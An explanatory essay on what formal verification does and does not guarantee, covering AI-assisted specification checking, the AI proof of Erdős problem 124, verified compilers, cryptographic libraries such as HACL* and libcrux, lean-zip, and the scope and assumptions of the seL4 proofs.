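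The researchers tested the tool on 3,234 pairs of an English requirement and a formal specification or theorem. Of these, 362 were in Dafny, 1,296 in Lean, 920 in Isabelle and 656 in Rocq. They made the faulty pairs by altering correct ones, for instance by changing a number or negating a statement. All 182 faulty Dafny pairs still passed the verifier. The researchers also rewrote about a third of all pairs without changing the meaning, so that a model couldn't score well just by detecting edits.

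The score was the average of the percentage of correct specifications that the tool accepted and the percentage of faulty ones that it rejected. A single model that saw both texts scored between 79.6 and 84.0, depending on the language, and the two-step method scored between 87.9 and 93.1. Most of the gain came from rejecting fewer correct specifications, though the tool still rejected between 8% and 22% of them. In Lean, it missed about 12% of the faulty ones. Better models may make the second step unnecessary, since in a variant where the judge also saw the formal text, the advantage over a single model nearly disappeared with the strongest of four judges. The planted faults are tidier than the ones people make. Back-translation can expose a mismatch between two texts, but a finding that they agree is only one model's judgment, and if the English request was wrong, a faithful specification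 will be wrong too.

*Mutation* gives firmer results on a narrower question. A tool makes a small change to a program that satisfies the specification and runs the verifier again. If the changed program still passes but gives a different output for some permitted input, the specification allows both behaviours. Anyone can confirm this by running both programs on that input. For the ladder, DafnyCert replaced the whole calculation with an instruction to return 0, and the verifier accepted it. With a single rung at height 463 and a maximum step of 1, the original program returns 462 and the changed one returns 0. The method automatically found such evidence for 92% of the weak specifications.

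To show that a specification is strong, DafnyCert uses the verifier to prove, from the specification alone, that any two outputs for the same input must be equal. This proof is conclusive, but it doesn't show that the output is the right one. The specification that removes the wrong end of the list would pass, because it allows exactly one output. Mutation can't reveal whether that output is the one people wanted either, or whether any freedom it finds in a specification was deliberate. Ma and colleagues add a check that comes closer to people's intentions. They had the original faulty code for every issue and required that it fail the new specification, though this works only for faults that somebody has already found.

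Lahiri (2026) argues in *Intent Formalization* that only the user can say whether a specification is correct, and describes a tool called TiCoder that keeps the questions to the user few and easy. A language model writes several candidate programs from a request such as "find the shared elements from two lists". TiCoder looks for inputs on which the programs disagree and asks the user about a concrete case, such as whether the lists [1, 2, 2] and [2, 2, 3] should give [2, 2]. A user who answers "no" has decided that the result shouldn't contain repeats, and TiCoder discards the programs that keep them. In a study, 15 professional developers judged AI-written code correctly 40% of the time without TiCoder and 84% of the time with it.

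That is a large effect from a small study on benchmark problems. An approved example settles what the user wants for that input, but not for inputs nobody thought to show. If all the candidate programs share a misreading, they won't disagree about it, so the user won't be asked about it. Approved examples can also expose weak specifications. Lahiri describes a specification for the shared-elements task that expert reviewers had rated strong. It required every item in the output to appear in both lists, with no repeats, which an empty list satisfies, as it did the first specification for sorting. Checking whether the specification would accept altered versions of the correct outputs revealed the gap.

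Shashank combines several of these ideas by having two models formalise a requirement independently, then using a tool to search for a behaviour that one version allows and the other forbids. In the hardware study, all 45 disagreements between the models reflected real errors. Under a strict rule for what counts as agreement, the method certified none of the 244 violated requirements, but it accepted only 31 of 104 formalised requirements on the correct designs, which left people to review the other 73. A looser rule accepted 64 but certified five violated requirements, and in four of those cases both models had made the same mistake.

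### Erdős problem 124

Sometimes the author is no longer alive to explain what was meant. The mathematician Paul Erdős, who died in 1996, left a huge number of conjectures, and Thomas Bloom has collected more than 1,100 of them on a website. Some are ambiguous, and Quanta Magazine reports that Bloom had to work out the most sensible version of each.

Problem 124 is about sums of powers. Choose several different whole numbers of at least 3, called bases, and list the powers of each. For the bases 3, 4 and 7 the lists are

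- 1, 3, 9, 27, …
- 1, 4, 16, 64, …
- 1, 7, 49, 343, …

Some whole numbers are sums of entries from these lists, with each entry used at most once. For example, 12 is 9 + 3. Erdős asked whether every sufficiently large number is such a sum when the fractions 1/(d − 1), added over all the bases d, total at least 1. For the bases 3, 4 and 7, the total is 1/2 + 1/3 + 1/6 = 1.

In *Formalization of Erdős problems*, the mathematician Boris Alexeev recounts running an AI system called Aristotle on several open problems overnight in November 2025. It produced a proof of Erdős problem 124, which Lean accepted.

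The theorem turned out to have a short proof. Mindplex's *Harmonic’s AI Aristotle claims solution to historic math puzzle* reports that the mathematician Terence Tao observed that it follows from a known result, Brown's criterion. The criterion applies here to a single list of all the powers in order of size. Every positive whole number is a sum of different entries if the list begins with 1 and no entry is greater than 1 plus the sum of the entries before it.

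To see that the powers meet this condition, take any entry x. For each base d, let y be the first power of d that is at least x. The powers of d below y add up to (y − 1)/(d − 1), which is at least (x − 1)/(d − 1). The fractions 1/(d − 1) add up to at least 1 over all the bases, so these smaller powers together add up to at least x − 1. So x is at most 1 plus the sum of the entries before it, and the criterion applies. This proves more than Erdős asked, since it covers every positive whole number, not only the large ones.

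Erdős had posed a harder version a year earlier with three colleagues (Burr, Erdös and colleagues, *Complete sequences of sets of integer powers*, 1996). In that version, each list starts at a higher power, so the 1s are missing. If the lists for 3, 4 and 7 start at 3, 4 and 7, numbers such as 5, 8 and 15 are no longer sums, and the question is whether every number beyond some point is a sum. The short proof fails here because the combined list doesn't begin with 1. The harder version also requires that the bases have no common factor, since sums of even numbers, for example, are always even.

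Bloom assessed the proof within a day or two, in a discussion that Nguyễn (2025) started, titled *Erdos 124 AI Solution*. He confirmed that the proof was correct and that the formal statement matched a problem Erdős had asked "in at least one source". But Aristotle had solved the easier version, which comes from two fairly obscure 1997 collections, and its proof appeared to have no bearing on the harder one. Bloom also doubted that anybody had thought seriously about the easier version in the decades it had officially been open, and he hadn't done so himself when he put it on the site.

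Bloom suggested that Erdős might have had the harder problem in mind and miswritten it, but called this speculation. He noted, as weak evidence against it, that the 1996 paper doesn't mention the easy argument, so its authors may have overlooked it. Tao thought Erdős had left out a key hypothesis, and Alexeev also thinks Erdős probably intended something else.

If they are right, the error was in the English, so neither comparing the Lean statement with the published problem nor back-translation would have caught it. Alexeev distinguishes this from simpler errors he has met while formalising Erdős's problems. In problem 480, somebody had typed m ≠ 0 instead of n ≠ 0, and Aristotle used the slip to produce a counterexample. Problem 56 lacked a condition that mathematicians had taken for granted, so Aristotle refuted it with numbers as small as 2, whereas the genuine counterexample involves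 the number 212. In all three cases, people rechecked the statement because the answer had come too easily.

Problem 124 shows how a correct proof can answer a different question from the one readers have in mind. It is a poor guide to what AI systems can prove, because they have since solved several Erdős problems that, according to Epoch AI, Bloom considers worthy of a high-level journal. Bloom's site has since reworded problem 124. In May 2026, Google DeepMind's *Erdős Problem 124*, a page of formal statements, listed the two versions separately. It credited Alexeev and Aristotle with solving the easier one and still listed the harder one as a conjecture.

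## Does "formally verified" mean free of bugs?

Formally verified software can still have bugs, and people who use formal methods have said so for decades. The first myth in *Seven Myths of Formal Methods* (Hall, 1990) is that these methods guarantee perfect software. Anthony Hall worked for Praxis, a British company that used formal methods on commercial projects. He thought this was the most important myth because it makes people treat the methods as all or nothing. If a proof is supposed to make software perfect, a single bug in a verified program refutes the whole approach, and critics had attacked it on those grounds. Hall replied that nobody wants crane builders to give up mathematics, even though they also can't prove that a real crane will behave as its designer calculated.

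Hall's second myth is that formal methods are only about proving programs correct. For one set of software-design tools, Praxis wrote about 340 pages of formal specification and about 58,000 lines of code, but did no proofs. Hall thought the company still benefited enormously, because writing the specification exposed mistakes early. So a product can be "developed using formal methods" without any proof.

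In *Lessons from Formally Verified Deployed Software Systems*, Huang, Ebersold and colleagues (2023) survey more than 30 deployed verified systems and deliberately call none of them "bug-free". Justifying that term would require proving that the specification is correct and complete, that the model matches the code, and that compilation preserves the code's meaning. The best evidence on how close verified software comes to being bug-free concerns compilers.

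### Random tests of C compilers

The Utah study that found errors in CompCert's unproved front end was mostly about ordinary compilers. *Finding and Understanding Bugs in C Compilers* (Yang, Chen and colleagues, 2011) describes Csmith, a tool that writes random C programs. Testers usually don't know the right output for a random input, so Csmith makes each program end by printing a checksum, a single number calculated from the final values of its variables. The tester compiles the same program with several compilers and runs the results. If one checksum differs from the others, the compiler used for that version is probably at fault.

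This works only if the program has exactly one meaning. The C standard at the time listed 191 kinds of operation with undefined results, such as adding two signed numbers when the sum is too big to store, and another 52 where the compiler may choose between several behaviours. Most of Csmith's 40,000 lines exist to avoid these. Voting could also fail if two compilers made the same mistake, but Yang and colleagues never saw two unrelated compilers give the same wrong answer.

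"Finding and Understanding Bugs in C Compilers" describes a three-year study that reported more than 325 previously unknown bugs, including 79 in GCC and 202 in LLVM, the two main open-source compilers. GCC's developers rated 25 of theirs serious enough to hold up a release. Every compiler in the study, including several that companies routinely use for safety-critical devices, crashed on some valid programs and silently mistranslated others. The GCC that came with one version of Ubuntu Linux mistranslated a five-line function so that it treated 1 as greater than 255.

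CompCert did much better, though it had problems beyond the six front-end errors. In two cases it produced a PowerPC instruction to reserve too much memory, 44,432 bytes in one of them. The instruction has only 16 bits for the size, so it can't reserve more than 32,768 bytes. CompCert's mathematical description of the processor left out that limit, so the proof went through. The assembler, the next program in the chain, rejected the instruction, and nobody got a faulty program. The proof was valid but relied on an incorrect model, as it did when OCaml's integers were treated as unlimited.

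After the developers fixed the errors, Yang and colleagues tested the newest version of CompCert for about six years of processor time and found no mistranslations, though they found some in every other compiler they tested. Yang's co-author John Regehr later ran a million random programs through CompCert 2.0 and another million through version 2.1, and again found no mistranslations.

Those later runs also show why "no bugs found" needs a comparison. Regehr compared CompCert with GCC and Clang, LLVM's C compiler, after switching off the optimisers in GCC and Clang. In two million programs, GCC and Clang made one mistake between them. On this evidence, a simple, mature, unverified compiler is nearly as reliable as CompCert. But CompCert optimises its output, so it produces better code than GCC and Clang do in that mode. Regehr expected GCC and Clang to mistranslate a few programs in a million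 with their optimisers on.

Xavier Leroy, CompCert's main developer, replied that Csmith had found "a bunch of nasty missing cases" in which the compiler stopped with an internal error. Users would call these failures bugs, but they don't contradict the theorem, which covers only the code that CompCert produces. In 2011, Csmith also didn't generate programs with recursion, text strings or fractional numbers, so the clean results don't extend to those.

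### Zero, two, five

The safety-critical software on line 14 of the Paris Métro, a driverless line that opened in October 1998, has perhaps the best record of any verified software. Matra Transport wrote it with the B method. Engineers using this method start from an abstract specification and turn it into code in small steps, proving at each step that the new version satisfies the one before. Matra wrote about 110,000 lines in B, from which tools generated 86,000 lines of Ada code. In 2007, Thierry Lecomte and colleagues at ClearSy, a French company that develops tools for the method, wrote that the software was still at version 1.0 and that nobody had found a bug in it after the proofs were complete, either in testing or in nearly nine years of service.

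ClearSy has an interest in the method's reputation, and the claim covers only the safety-critical software. A driverless metro is also a favourable case because engineers built its tracks and trains to a specification. This makes assumptions about the surroundings easier to get right than assumptions about wet runways.

HACL\*, a library of cryptographic code, runs in messier conditions, on many kinds of computer and inside the Firefox browser and Linux. Its developers wrote and proved 245,000 lines in F\*, a programming language with a built-in verifier, and translated them into 135,000 lines of C and assembly code. Another 1,800 lines of C, called stubs, connect it to particular platforms and have no proof. *The strengths and limits of formal verification* (Bhargavan, 2026) reports that between 2017 and 2026 the developers twice found mistakes in the specifications and had to change both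 code and proofs. More often, users found bugs in the stubs, for example on machines that store the bytes of a number in the opposite order.

Karthikeyan Bhargavan, who has worked closely on HACL\*, doesn't say how many stub bugs there were, but most of the problems came from a part about one seventy-fifth the size of the rest. Other projects show a similar pattern. In 2017, Pedro Fonseca and colleagues found 16 bugs in three verified distributed systems, none of them in the proved protocols.

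Tokeneer has a more mixed record. It is an experimental system that controls entry to a secure room by checking a smart card and a fingerprint. The US National Security Agency paid Praxis to rebuild part of it to find out whether a company could meet a high security standard at reasonable cost. Three people working part-time spent 260 person-days on it and wrote 9,939 lines of core code. They proved that the code was free of run-time errors and had some of the required security properties. In 2006 the makers reported that neither independent testing nor use since delivery had revealed any defect.

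Then Praxis released the whole project in 2008 for anyone to examine. LRI, a French computer science laboratory, advertised a talk that put the number of bugs at two, though the speaker had also found 12 "interesting" scenarios by generating tests from a model of the system. Janet Barnes worked for Tokeneer's developer, by then called Altran Praxis, and her paper *Experiences in the Industrial use of Formal Methods* (2011) reports five defects in the core. Two were harmless in the code as it stood, but the other three were potential security holes.

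Barnes explains what would have caught each of those three. A newer version of the proof tools, on the strictest settings, would have detected one. Proving the remaining security properties, which the project had not done, would have exposed another. Checking which lines of code the tests had run, an ordinary testing practice, could have revealed the last.

Five defects in almost 10,000 lines is still a very low number. On a mailing list for safety engineers, Jones (2017), in *Bursting the formal methods bubble*, suggested that the number was low because few people had ever used the software in earnest. Jones also cited an analysis that had found 20 new problems, half of which could lead to system failure. The point about use is hard to dismiss, because Tokeneer's card reader, fingerprint scanner and door were all simulated. A count of known bugs also depends on how hard people have looked,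 and Tokeneer's was zero until outsiders could read the code.

### The libcrux dispute

Cryspen sells "high-assurance" software and maintains libcrux, a cryptographic library written in Rust. Part of libcrux comes from HACL\*. Newer parts include implementations of ML-KEM and ML-DSA, US standards for key exchange and digital signatures that are meant to resist quantum computers. Bhargavan is Cryspen's chief research scientist. The main critic, Nadim Kobeissi, runs Symbolic Software, which sells security audits.

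In November 2025 the cryptography engineer Filippo Valsorda reported that libcrux, Cryspen's cryptography library, produced different keys and signatures from the same starting data on different computers. Libcrux uses a special processor instruction on computers that have it and a substitute routine on those that don't. The substitute routine, which had no proof, contained an error. According to Symbolic Software's *On the Promises of 'High-Assurance' Cryptography* (2026), Cryspen fixed the bug without announcing it, and the only security advisory came from a third party.

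That post, of 5 February 2026, reported several more faults. The easiest to understand is in hpke-rs, another of Cryspen's libraries, which encrypts a series of messages under one key. Each message needs a unique number, called a *nonce*. With AES-GCM, a common cipher, an attacker who sees two messages with the same nonce can work out the key that protects messages against forgery. The library derived its nonces from a 32-bit counter, which can't go beyond 4,294,967,295. It tested whether the counter had reached a limit, but that limit was larger than 32 bits can hold, so the test never succeeded. In the version that users run, the counter would go back to zero and the nonces would repeat. This would take about 50 days at a thousand messages a second, so few applications were in danger, but the consequences for any that got that far would be severe.

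Cryspen responded by blocking Symbolic Software's account and closing its proposed fixes, according to Symbolic Software, and then adopted the same fixes four days later. On 12 February Bhargavan published the company's reply. In it, Cryspen explained that verified libraries can have bugs, that not all of libcrux is verified and that the library is still in pre-release. The company accepted responsibility for the substitute routine ("mea culpa") and mentioned one other fault, but not hpke-rs. The rest of the dispute centred on its statement that "So far, no bugs have been found in the verified code".

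Symbolic Software's *We Found Bugs in Cryspen's Verified Code* (2026) appeared the same day with three counterexamples, all in ML-KEM.

The first is in the specification. ML-KEM works with whole numbers from 0 to 3,328 and shortens some of them to d bits to save space. To restore a shortened number x, the recipient multiplies it by 3,329, divides by 2^d and rounds to the nearest whole number. Programmers usually round a division by adding half the divisor first and then dropping the remainder, which gives

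(3329 · x + 2^(d−1)) / 2^d.

The specification added 1,664 instead. That is half of 3,329, rounded down, and is correct for the opposite operation, which divides by 3,329. Somebody had evidently used the same constant for both operations. With d = 4, a 1 becomes 312 instead of 208, and a 0 becomes 104 instead of 0. Symbolic Software states that the two formulas disagree on every input for each value of d that ML-KEM uses. This is slightly exaggerated, because they often agree for d = 11.

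The second fault is also in the specification. ML-KEM represents its data as lists of 256 numbers and converts them to another form in which multiplication is fast. One line of the specification added a product in that form to numbers in the ordinary form, without first converting the product back. The result is meaningless, like adding a temperature in Fahrenheit to one in Celsius.

The third fault is in the proof for a routine that reads 12-bit numbers, which run from 0 to 4,095. The proof relied on a false supporting statement that every one of these numbers fits in a single bit. The author had copied the statement from the one-bit version of the routine and left the 1 in place. Anything can be proved from a false statement, so the proof established nothing.

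The running code was correct in all three places. The faults survived because F\* had never checked the proofs that would have exposed them. Libcrux's build files set F\* to accept certain modules without proof, including the ones at issue here, much as the sorting textbook's placeholder command does. Yet the project's status page listed those modules as fully verified. Bhargavan replied that developers must re-verify all the code before merging any change. Symbolic Software searched the project and found no automated run that switched on full checking for the slowest modules, so both claims can be true only if "all the code" excludes those modules.

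Trying to finish the proofs would have revealed the first two faults. In both, the code computed the correct function but the specification defined a different one, so nobody could have proved that they matched. Symbolic Software therefore can't be right about these two when it argues that even finished proofs would have shown only that the code matched a wrong definition.

Five days later, Symbolic Software (2026) disclosed faults in the code that checks ML-DSA signatures. The standard requires the checker to reject a signature that contains numbers above a certain size, but the line in libcrux that should have done this had no effect. Cryspen merged fixes for this and a related fault on 4 March and credited the finder. Public advisories such as GitLab's *libcrux-ml-dsa* describe both faults.

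*Verification Theatre* (Kobeissi, 2026), which calls Cryspen "CE Labs", was last revised in June. Its final count is thirteen vulnerabilities, eleven of them new. Nine were in unverified code, including a byte-order bug that made decryption fail in the messaging app Signal. Four were in specifications and proofs: the three in ML-KEM and a false description of an Intel multiplication instruction that some of the ML-DSA proofs relied on.

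| Fault | Location | Effect on users |
|---|---|---|
| Substitute for a processor instruction | Unverified code | Wrong keys and signatures on some machines |
| Message counter goes back to zero | Unverified code | Repeated nonces after 4.3 billion messages |
| Size check in ML-DSA has no effect | Unverified code | Could accept signatures the standard rejects |
| Wrong rounding constant in ML-KEM | Specification | None, because the code was right |
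| Missing conversion in ML-KEM | Specification | None, because the code was right |
| 12-bit numbers "fit in one bit" | Proof | None, but the proof was worthless |

Despite their tone, both sides accept that libcrux had real bugs in unverified code, that a proof applies only to the code and properties it covers, and that developers should say clearly where the verification boundary lies. They disagree about whether anybody found a bug "in the verified code". If verified code means code with a complete, computer-checked proof, Bhargavan's sentence is correct, because none of the thirteen faults is a wrong output from such code. But by that definition, libcrux contained less verified code than its own status page listed. For somebody choosing a library, the wrong status page matters more than the wrong constant, because few users can read an F\* specification to check what a "yes" on that page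 means.

Both companies had money at stake. Cryspen's business depends on people trusting verified software, while Symbolic Software gains audit customers when people distrust it. In May, Symbolic Software (2026) also released hpke-ng, a competitor to hpke-rs that it advertises as faster, smaller and harder. The evidence for the bugs doesn't depend on either company's motives, since readers can redo the arithmetic for the rounding constant by hand. Motives matter more for the account of how Cryspen behaved, because most of it comes from its critic.

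Kobeissi calls the gap between what developers claim and what they have verified "verification theatre". The paper compares libcrux with a verified cryptographic library from Amazon and finds the same types of failure in both, but large differences in how well the developers document the boundary of what is verified and whether they routinely run the proofs. Cryspen has changed some of its practices. In *libcrux 0.0.4*, it promises a security advisory for every release from February 2026 that fixes a bug, though it still introduces the library as "The Formally Verified Cryptography Library".

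### "Lean proved this program was correct; then I found a bug"

The kirancodes.me post *Lean proved this program was correct; then I found a bug* drew attention in April 2026. It concerns lean-zip, a version of the compression library zlib that ten AI agents wrote and verified in Lean. According to the post, one of the main theorems is that compressing any data under a gigabyte and then decompressing the result gives back the original.

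One tester removed the theorems and documentation from lean-zip, so that an AI agent wouldn't know the code was verified, and asked the agent to break it. The agent used 16 programs to feed the code random and malformed data, completing 105,823,818 runs in about 19 hours. It found two bugs.

One bug is in the part of lean-zip that opens ZIP archives. A ZIP file records the size of its contents, and this code reserves that much memory without checking the figure against the size of the file. A 156-byte file with a recorded content size of several exabytes crashes the program. The archive code had no theorems. The author says near the start of the post that nobody had verified it, but then describes everything left after the removals as "purely the verified code", which shows how easily people lose track of which code has been verified.

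The second bug is in Lean's runtime, the C++ code that every compiled Lean program needs to run. To store n bytes, the runtime reserves n + 24. If n is the largest number that fits in 64 bits, the sum wraps round to 23, so the runtime reserves only 23 bytes. Any data beyond that overwrites other parts of memory, which is a classic way for attackers to take over a program. The proofs assume that the runtime works, so it is part of the trusted base. The bug affected every version of Lean up to that time.

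So the title is misleading, since the Lean proofs covered neither faulty part. The theorem is also narrower than "correct" suggests. It covers only data that lean-zip has compressed itself, whereas an attacker would send other data. On its own, it would also hold for a program that copied data unchanged instead of compressing it, though lean-zip has other theorems about the compression format. A presentation that June still summarized the achievement as an AI having "proved the code correct" (Lean, 2026).

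In July, somebody published a supposed disproof of the Collatz conjecture, a famous open problem about whole numbers. Openwall (2026) reports that Lean's kernel, which checks its proofs, accepted the disproof on the strictest settings, and so did Nanoda, an independently written checker. Three days later, another programmer traced the result to a bug in Lean's kernel. A second checker is good protection against random failures, but here it accepted the same false proof. Openwall worries mainly about proofs that arrive with untrusted code, where an attacker may be looking for such a bug. A developer honestly trying to prove something is much less likely to hit one by accident.

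### What a proof does buy

Those 105 million runs produced no memory errors in lean-zip's own code. The original zlib is written in C, where such errors have caused security problems for decades. The agent, which had no information about the proofs, described lean-zip as one of the most memory-safe programs it had analysed. Lean rules out these errors in all code written in it, including the archive code, which nobody had proved anything about.

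Verification typically removes a whole class of error from the code it covers. Bhargavan divides most bugs in cryptographic libraries into memory errors, wrong results and leaks through side channels, such as how long a calculation takes. The F\* proofs deal with the first two. A reviewer of HACL\* can concentrate on the specifications and 1,800 lines of stubs, and rely on the proof for the arithmetic in the other 135,000 lines.

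Verification also lets developers take risks that would otherwise be reckless. Verified Garbage (2026) announced a cryptographic library of that name in November, written entirely by language models in assembly code for six processor families. Hand-written assembly is fast but hard to review. The models can optimise it aggressively because a Lean proof has to show that each new version still computes the specified function and that its running time reveals no secrets. Language models also wrote the specifications, which people then reviewed.

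That review has to be good. In libcrux, the wrong rounding constant in the specification did no harm because programmers had written the code separately and got it right. A model that wrote its code to fit the specification would have copied the mistake. Running the library on the published test examples for each algorithm would probably catch such a mistake within seconds. This is one reason Bhargavan considers testing as essential for verified libraries as for any others.

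The message counter in hpke-rs had an integer overflow bug that testing would probably miss, because an ordinary test would have to send 4.3 billion messages to trigger it. Verifiers routinely catch integer overflows, although Symbolic Software groups this one with bugs that formal verification isn't designed to catch. It got through because nobody had run a verifier on that code. A verifier that has to prove that adding 1 never exceeds the limit would fail at that line immediately. After the fix, the proof covers every possible number of messages, as long as the developers rerun it whenever they change the code.

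## Does "formally verified" mean secure?

Cryspen could repair each of the libcrux faults by making the code, the specification and the proof agree again. But even when all three agree, a program that does exactly what its specification says may still let an attacker learn a secret.

Anthropic describes what Claude proved about the 123 libraries as "security properties". The description is partly fair, because attackers often break in through memory errors, which the proofs rule out. But the property proved is only that a program exits normally, so a program that prints its owner's password before exiting normally would still satisfy it.

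### A correct program that leaks its secret

Imagine a device that stores one secret bit and displays one bit that anyone can read. Its specification is "the display shows 0 or 1". Three programs satisfy it:

| Program | Display if the secret is 0 | Display if the secret is 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Always shows 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Always shows 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Shows the secret | 0 | 1 |

The third program reveals the secret, yet one could still prove that it meets the specification. Whoever wrote the specification may have had a coin toss in mind, but the specification only requires the program to display one of two values.

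A program *refines* its specification when it does only things that the specification allows. Each step of the B method is a refinement, and engineers expect it to preserve whatever they proved about the previous version, but here it doesn't preserve secrecy. Someone who knows only the specification learns nothing from seeing a 1, because a 1 is possible with either secret. The third program removes two of the four possible combinations of secret and display, and this removes the uncertainty that protected the secret. Jeremy Jacob described this problem in 1989, and researchers call it the *refinement paradox*. It could easily happen in real software. For example, if a specification for network messages leaves open what fills the unused bytes at the end, a program that fills them with leftover data from memory could send out part of a password.

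The missing requirement is *noninterference*, which Joseph Goguen and José Meseguer defined in 1982. Let f(h, l) be what an observer sees when a program runs with secret input h and public input l. In its simplest form, noninterference requires that

f(h₁, l) = f(h₂, l) for all secrets h₁ and h₂ and every public input l.

In other words, changing the secret changes nothing that the observer can see. The first two programs meet this requirement and the third doesn't.

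The formula has to compare two runs because no rule that examines one run at a time can accept the two harmless programs and reject the leaky one. To accept both the program that always shows 0 and the one that always shows 1, a one-run rule must allow either output with either secret. Those four runs include both runs of the leaky program, so the rule accepts that program too. Michael Clarkson and Fred Schneider introduced the name *hyperproperties* for requirements on a program's whole set of runs.

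A specification that leaves a choice open has no single output f(h, l), so the definition needs extending. A lenient version requires that any output possible with one secret also be possible with every other. The specification "0 or 1" passes, but the leaky program that refines it fails. A strict version requires all runs with the same public input to look the same to the observer. Refinement preserves this version, since removing runs can't create two that differ, but "0 or 1" fails it. Toby Murray and colleagues used a strict version in their confidentiality proof for the operating system kernel seL4, and had to remove choices from the kernel's specification that an application could have observed.

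Full noninterference would forbid a login page from replying "wrong password", because the reply depends on the password. Practical policies therefore list the information flows they permit and forbid the rest.

### What a correct compiler may delete

Programmers often overwrite a password or key with zeros after use so that a later fault can't expose it. OWASP's *Insecure Compiler Optimization*, a page in a security guide, explains how a compiler can undo this precaution. Optimising compilers remove *dead stores*, which are writes to memory that the program never reads. Nothing reads the zeros, so the compiler deletes the instruction that writes them. The program runs slightly faster and its output is the same, but the password stays in memory. Trail of Bits' *Towards Practical Security Optimizations for Binaries* (2022) gives the same example with a cryptographic key and notes that this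 kind of problem occurs despite the testing and certification that compilers go through.

A compiler can delete the code that erases a password from memory and still satisfy a theorem that the compiled program gives the same results as the source code. In *The Correctness-Security Gap in Compiler Optimization* (2015), D'Silva, Payer and Song showed that several standard optimisations can cause security problems like this even though researchers had formally proved them correct. They traced the problem to proofs that model the state of the program but not the state of the machine running it. In C, a function's local variables cease to exist when the function returns, so a password stored in one no longer exists in the model, but its bytes are still in the real machine's memory.

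D'Silva and colleagues also discuss optimisations that make a program's running time depend on a secret, and compilers that delete security checks. A compiler may assume that a program never performs an operation that C leaves undefined, and so delete a check for the consequences of such an operation as redundant. At a hacking contest in 2020, a team escaped from the Chrome browser's protective sandbox by exploiting the absence of a check that a compiler had removed.

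People disagree about who is at fault. Xu, Lu and colleagues write in *Silent Bugs Matter* that compiler developers expect programmers to know all the rules of the language, while programmers may wrongly assume that their code is secure as written. Formally, the compiler developers have the stronger case, because the C standard never required compilers to keep the zeros. Stating such requirements explicitly therefore helps. The 2023 version of the standard adds a function for wiping memory whose effect compilers are meant to preserve. In 2020 Gilles Barthe and colleagues proved that a modified CompCert preserves a coding discipline that keeps secrets from affecting a program's running time.

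### What the seL4 proofs cover

seL4 is the best test of how far proofs can go towards security. A kernel is the part of an operating system that has full control of the hardware, and seL4 is a *microkernel*, which leaves everything it can, including device drivers and file systems, to ordinary programs running outside it. According to Heiser (2026), one of its creators, seL4 has 10,000 to 12,000 lines of code. Mainstream operating systems have tens of millions.

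According to the seL4 project, its developers finished their proof of functional correctness on 29 July 2009. Heiser says this took 11 person-years and 200,000 lines of proof for 8,500 lines of C. The proof shows that the C code does only what an abstract specification allows, which rules out buffer overflows and many other common programming errors. It assumes that the compiler, assembly code, hardware and start-up code are correct, as Gerwin Klein and colleagues reported in *seL4*.

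This theorem did not establish whether the specification kept applications apart. If the specification had let every application read every other application's memory, a kernel that allowed this would have been functionally correct. Nobody can prove that a specification has every property people expect of it, but Heiser argues that proving particular properties brings us closer to that assurance.

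| Proof | First completed | What it establishes |
|---|---|---|
| Functional correctness | 2009 | The C code does only what the specification allows |
| Integrity | 2011 | An application can't change data without permission |
| Confidentiality | 2013 | An application can't learn information without permission, through any channel in the model |
| Binary correctness | 2013 | The compiled code behaves as the first proof assumed the C code would |

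The last of these removes the need to trust the compiler. The project also claims availability, meaning that one application can't interfere with another's access to resources. For memory, this follows largely from the design. The kernel never draws on a common pool, so an application that asks it to create something must supply the memory from its own share.

The security theorems hold only for correctly configured systems. According to the seL4 project, integrity requires that isolated components have no write access to each other. Confidentiality holds between *domains*, which are groups of programs that take turns running on a schedule, and not between every pair of programs. NICTA (2013), the Australian research organisation behind the proof, listed two further restrictions when it presented the confidentiality theorem: the kernel could not deliver interrupts from devices, and direct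 memory access (DMA), which lets devices such as network cards read and write memory without going through the processor, had to be off.

Such conditions can be awkward. Until June 2026, the timetable had to stay fixed for the system's entire life. That month Proofcraft (2026), a company founded by leaders of the verification work, delivered a verified version that can switch between timetables, so a system can give its domains long turns while it starts up and short ones afterwards.

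### The assumptions, and a crash in July 2026

seL4's *What the Proofs Assume* lists what remains to trust. It includes about 340 lines of assembly code for Arm processors, about 1,200 lines of start-up code, and the correct handling of caches, the small fast memories that hold copies of recently used data. Devices with DMA must be absent or well behaved, because a faulty one could overwrite the kernel. The hardware must work as the model predicts. The page also admits that part of the reasoning about virtual memory isn't derived from first principles, so readers have to trust that the authors thought of every necessary condition.

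seL4 version 16.0.0, released on 22 July (seL4, 2026), fixed a critical fault in one of these areas. On some 32-bit Arm systems, an application could crash the whole system by requesting a cache operation on a page of memory that was no longer mapped, because the kernel didn't check for this. Every earlier version had the fault, including in verified configurations. The proofs assume that cache operations don't affect the kernel's behaviour, so the proofs still held despite the missing check. The same release fixed a fault on Arm that let one program overwrite another's register value. That fault also affected verified configurations and was in an area that the proofs assume is correct.

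Four months earlier, Heiser had written in an article that the verification leaves no possibility of kernel crashes. This is still true under the proof's assumptions, which the article mentions. Anyone who repeated the claim without those assumptions was wrong about every affected system. The danger was smaller than "critical" suggests, though, because an application needs unusual privileges to cause the crash, and the project's two main toolkits for building systems don't give components those privileges.

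The project also reports no functional-correctness defects in verified code since 2009, and small defects in every class of unverified code. Whether the July crash counts against that record depends on how a defect is defined, as in the libcrux dispute. The kernel omitted a check it needed, but this didn't make the theorem false.

Which properties have been proved also depends on the processor. On 64-bit Arm, Proofcraft proved functional correctness in 2024, integrity in 2025 and confidentiality only on 21 August 2026. A version for systems that mix critical and less critical tasks got its first functional-correctness proof in June, for RISC-V processors. Work on such proofs uncovered several faults that were fixed in version 16.0.0. When Heiser wrote, the proofs still did not cover the use of several processor cores at once.

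There is also a gap between seL4's proofs and its manual. *Two interfaces for seL4 kernel verification* (Sison, 2026) reports that nobody had proved that the kernel's formal specification matches the manual's English descriptions of the requests applications can make. Requests that wait for another program are particularly hard to verify, because any number of unrelated events may happen before the answer arrives. Sison's group had almost finished the proofs for a few such cases in July. Until proofs cover the rest, anyone proving something about an application on seL4 has to assume that the manual is right.

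### Leaks through time

A program whose answers are always correct can still leak information through how long it takes to respond. Suppose a program checks a password letter by letter and stops at the first mismatch. It takes slightly longer when more of the first letters are right. For a password of eight lower-case letters, an attacker who sees only "yes" or "no" may need up to 26⁸ guesses, about 209 billion, but one who can also measure the time precisely needs at most 26 × 8 = 208.

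The seL4 confidentiality proof assumes that its hardware model includes every relevant information channel, but the project says, "We know this not to be the case." The model leaves out time, so it can't represent an attacker who measures how long operations take.

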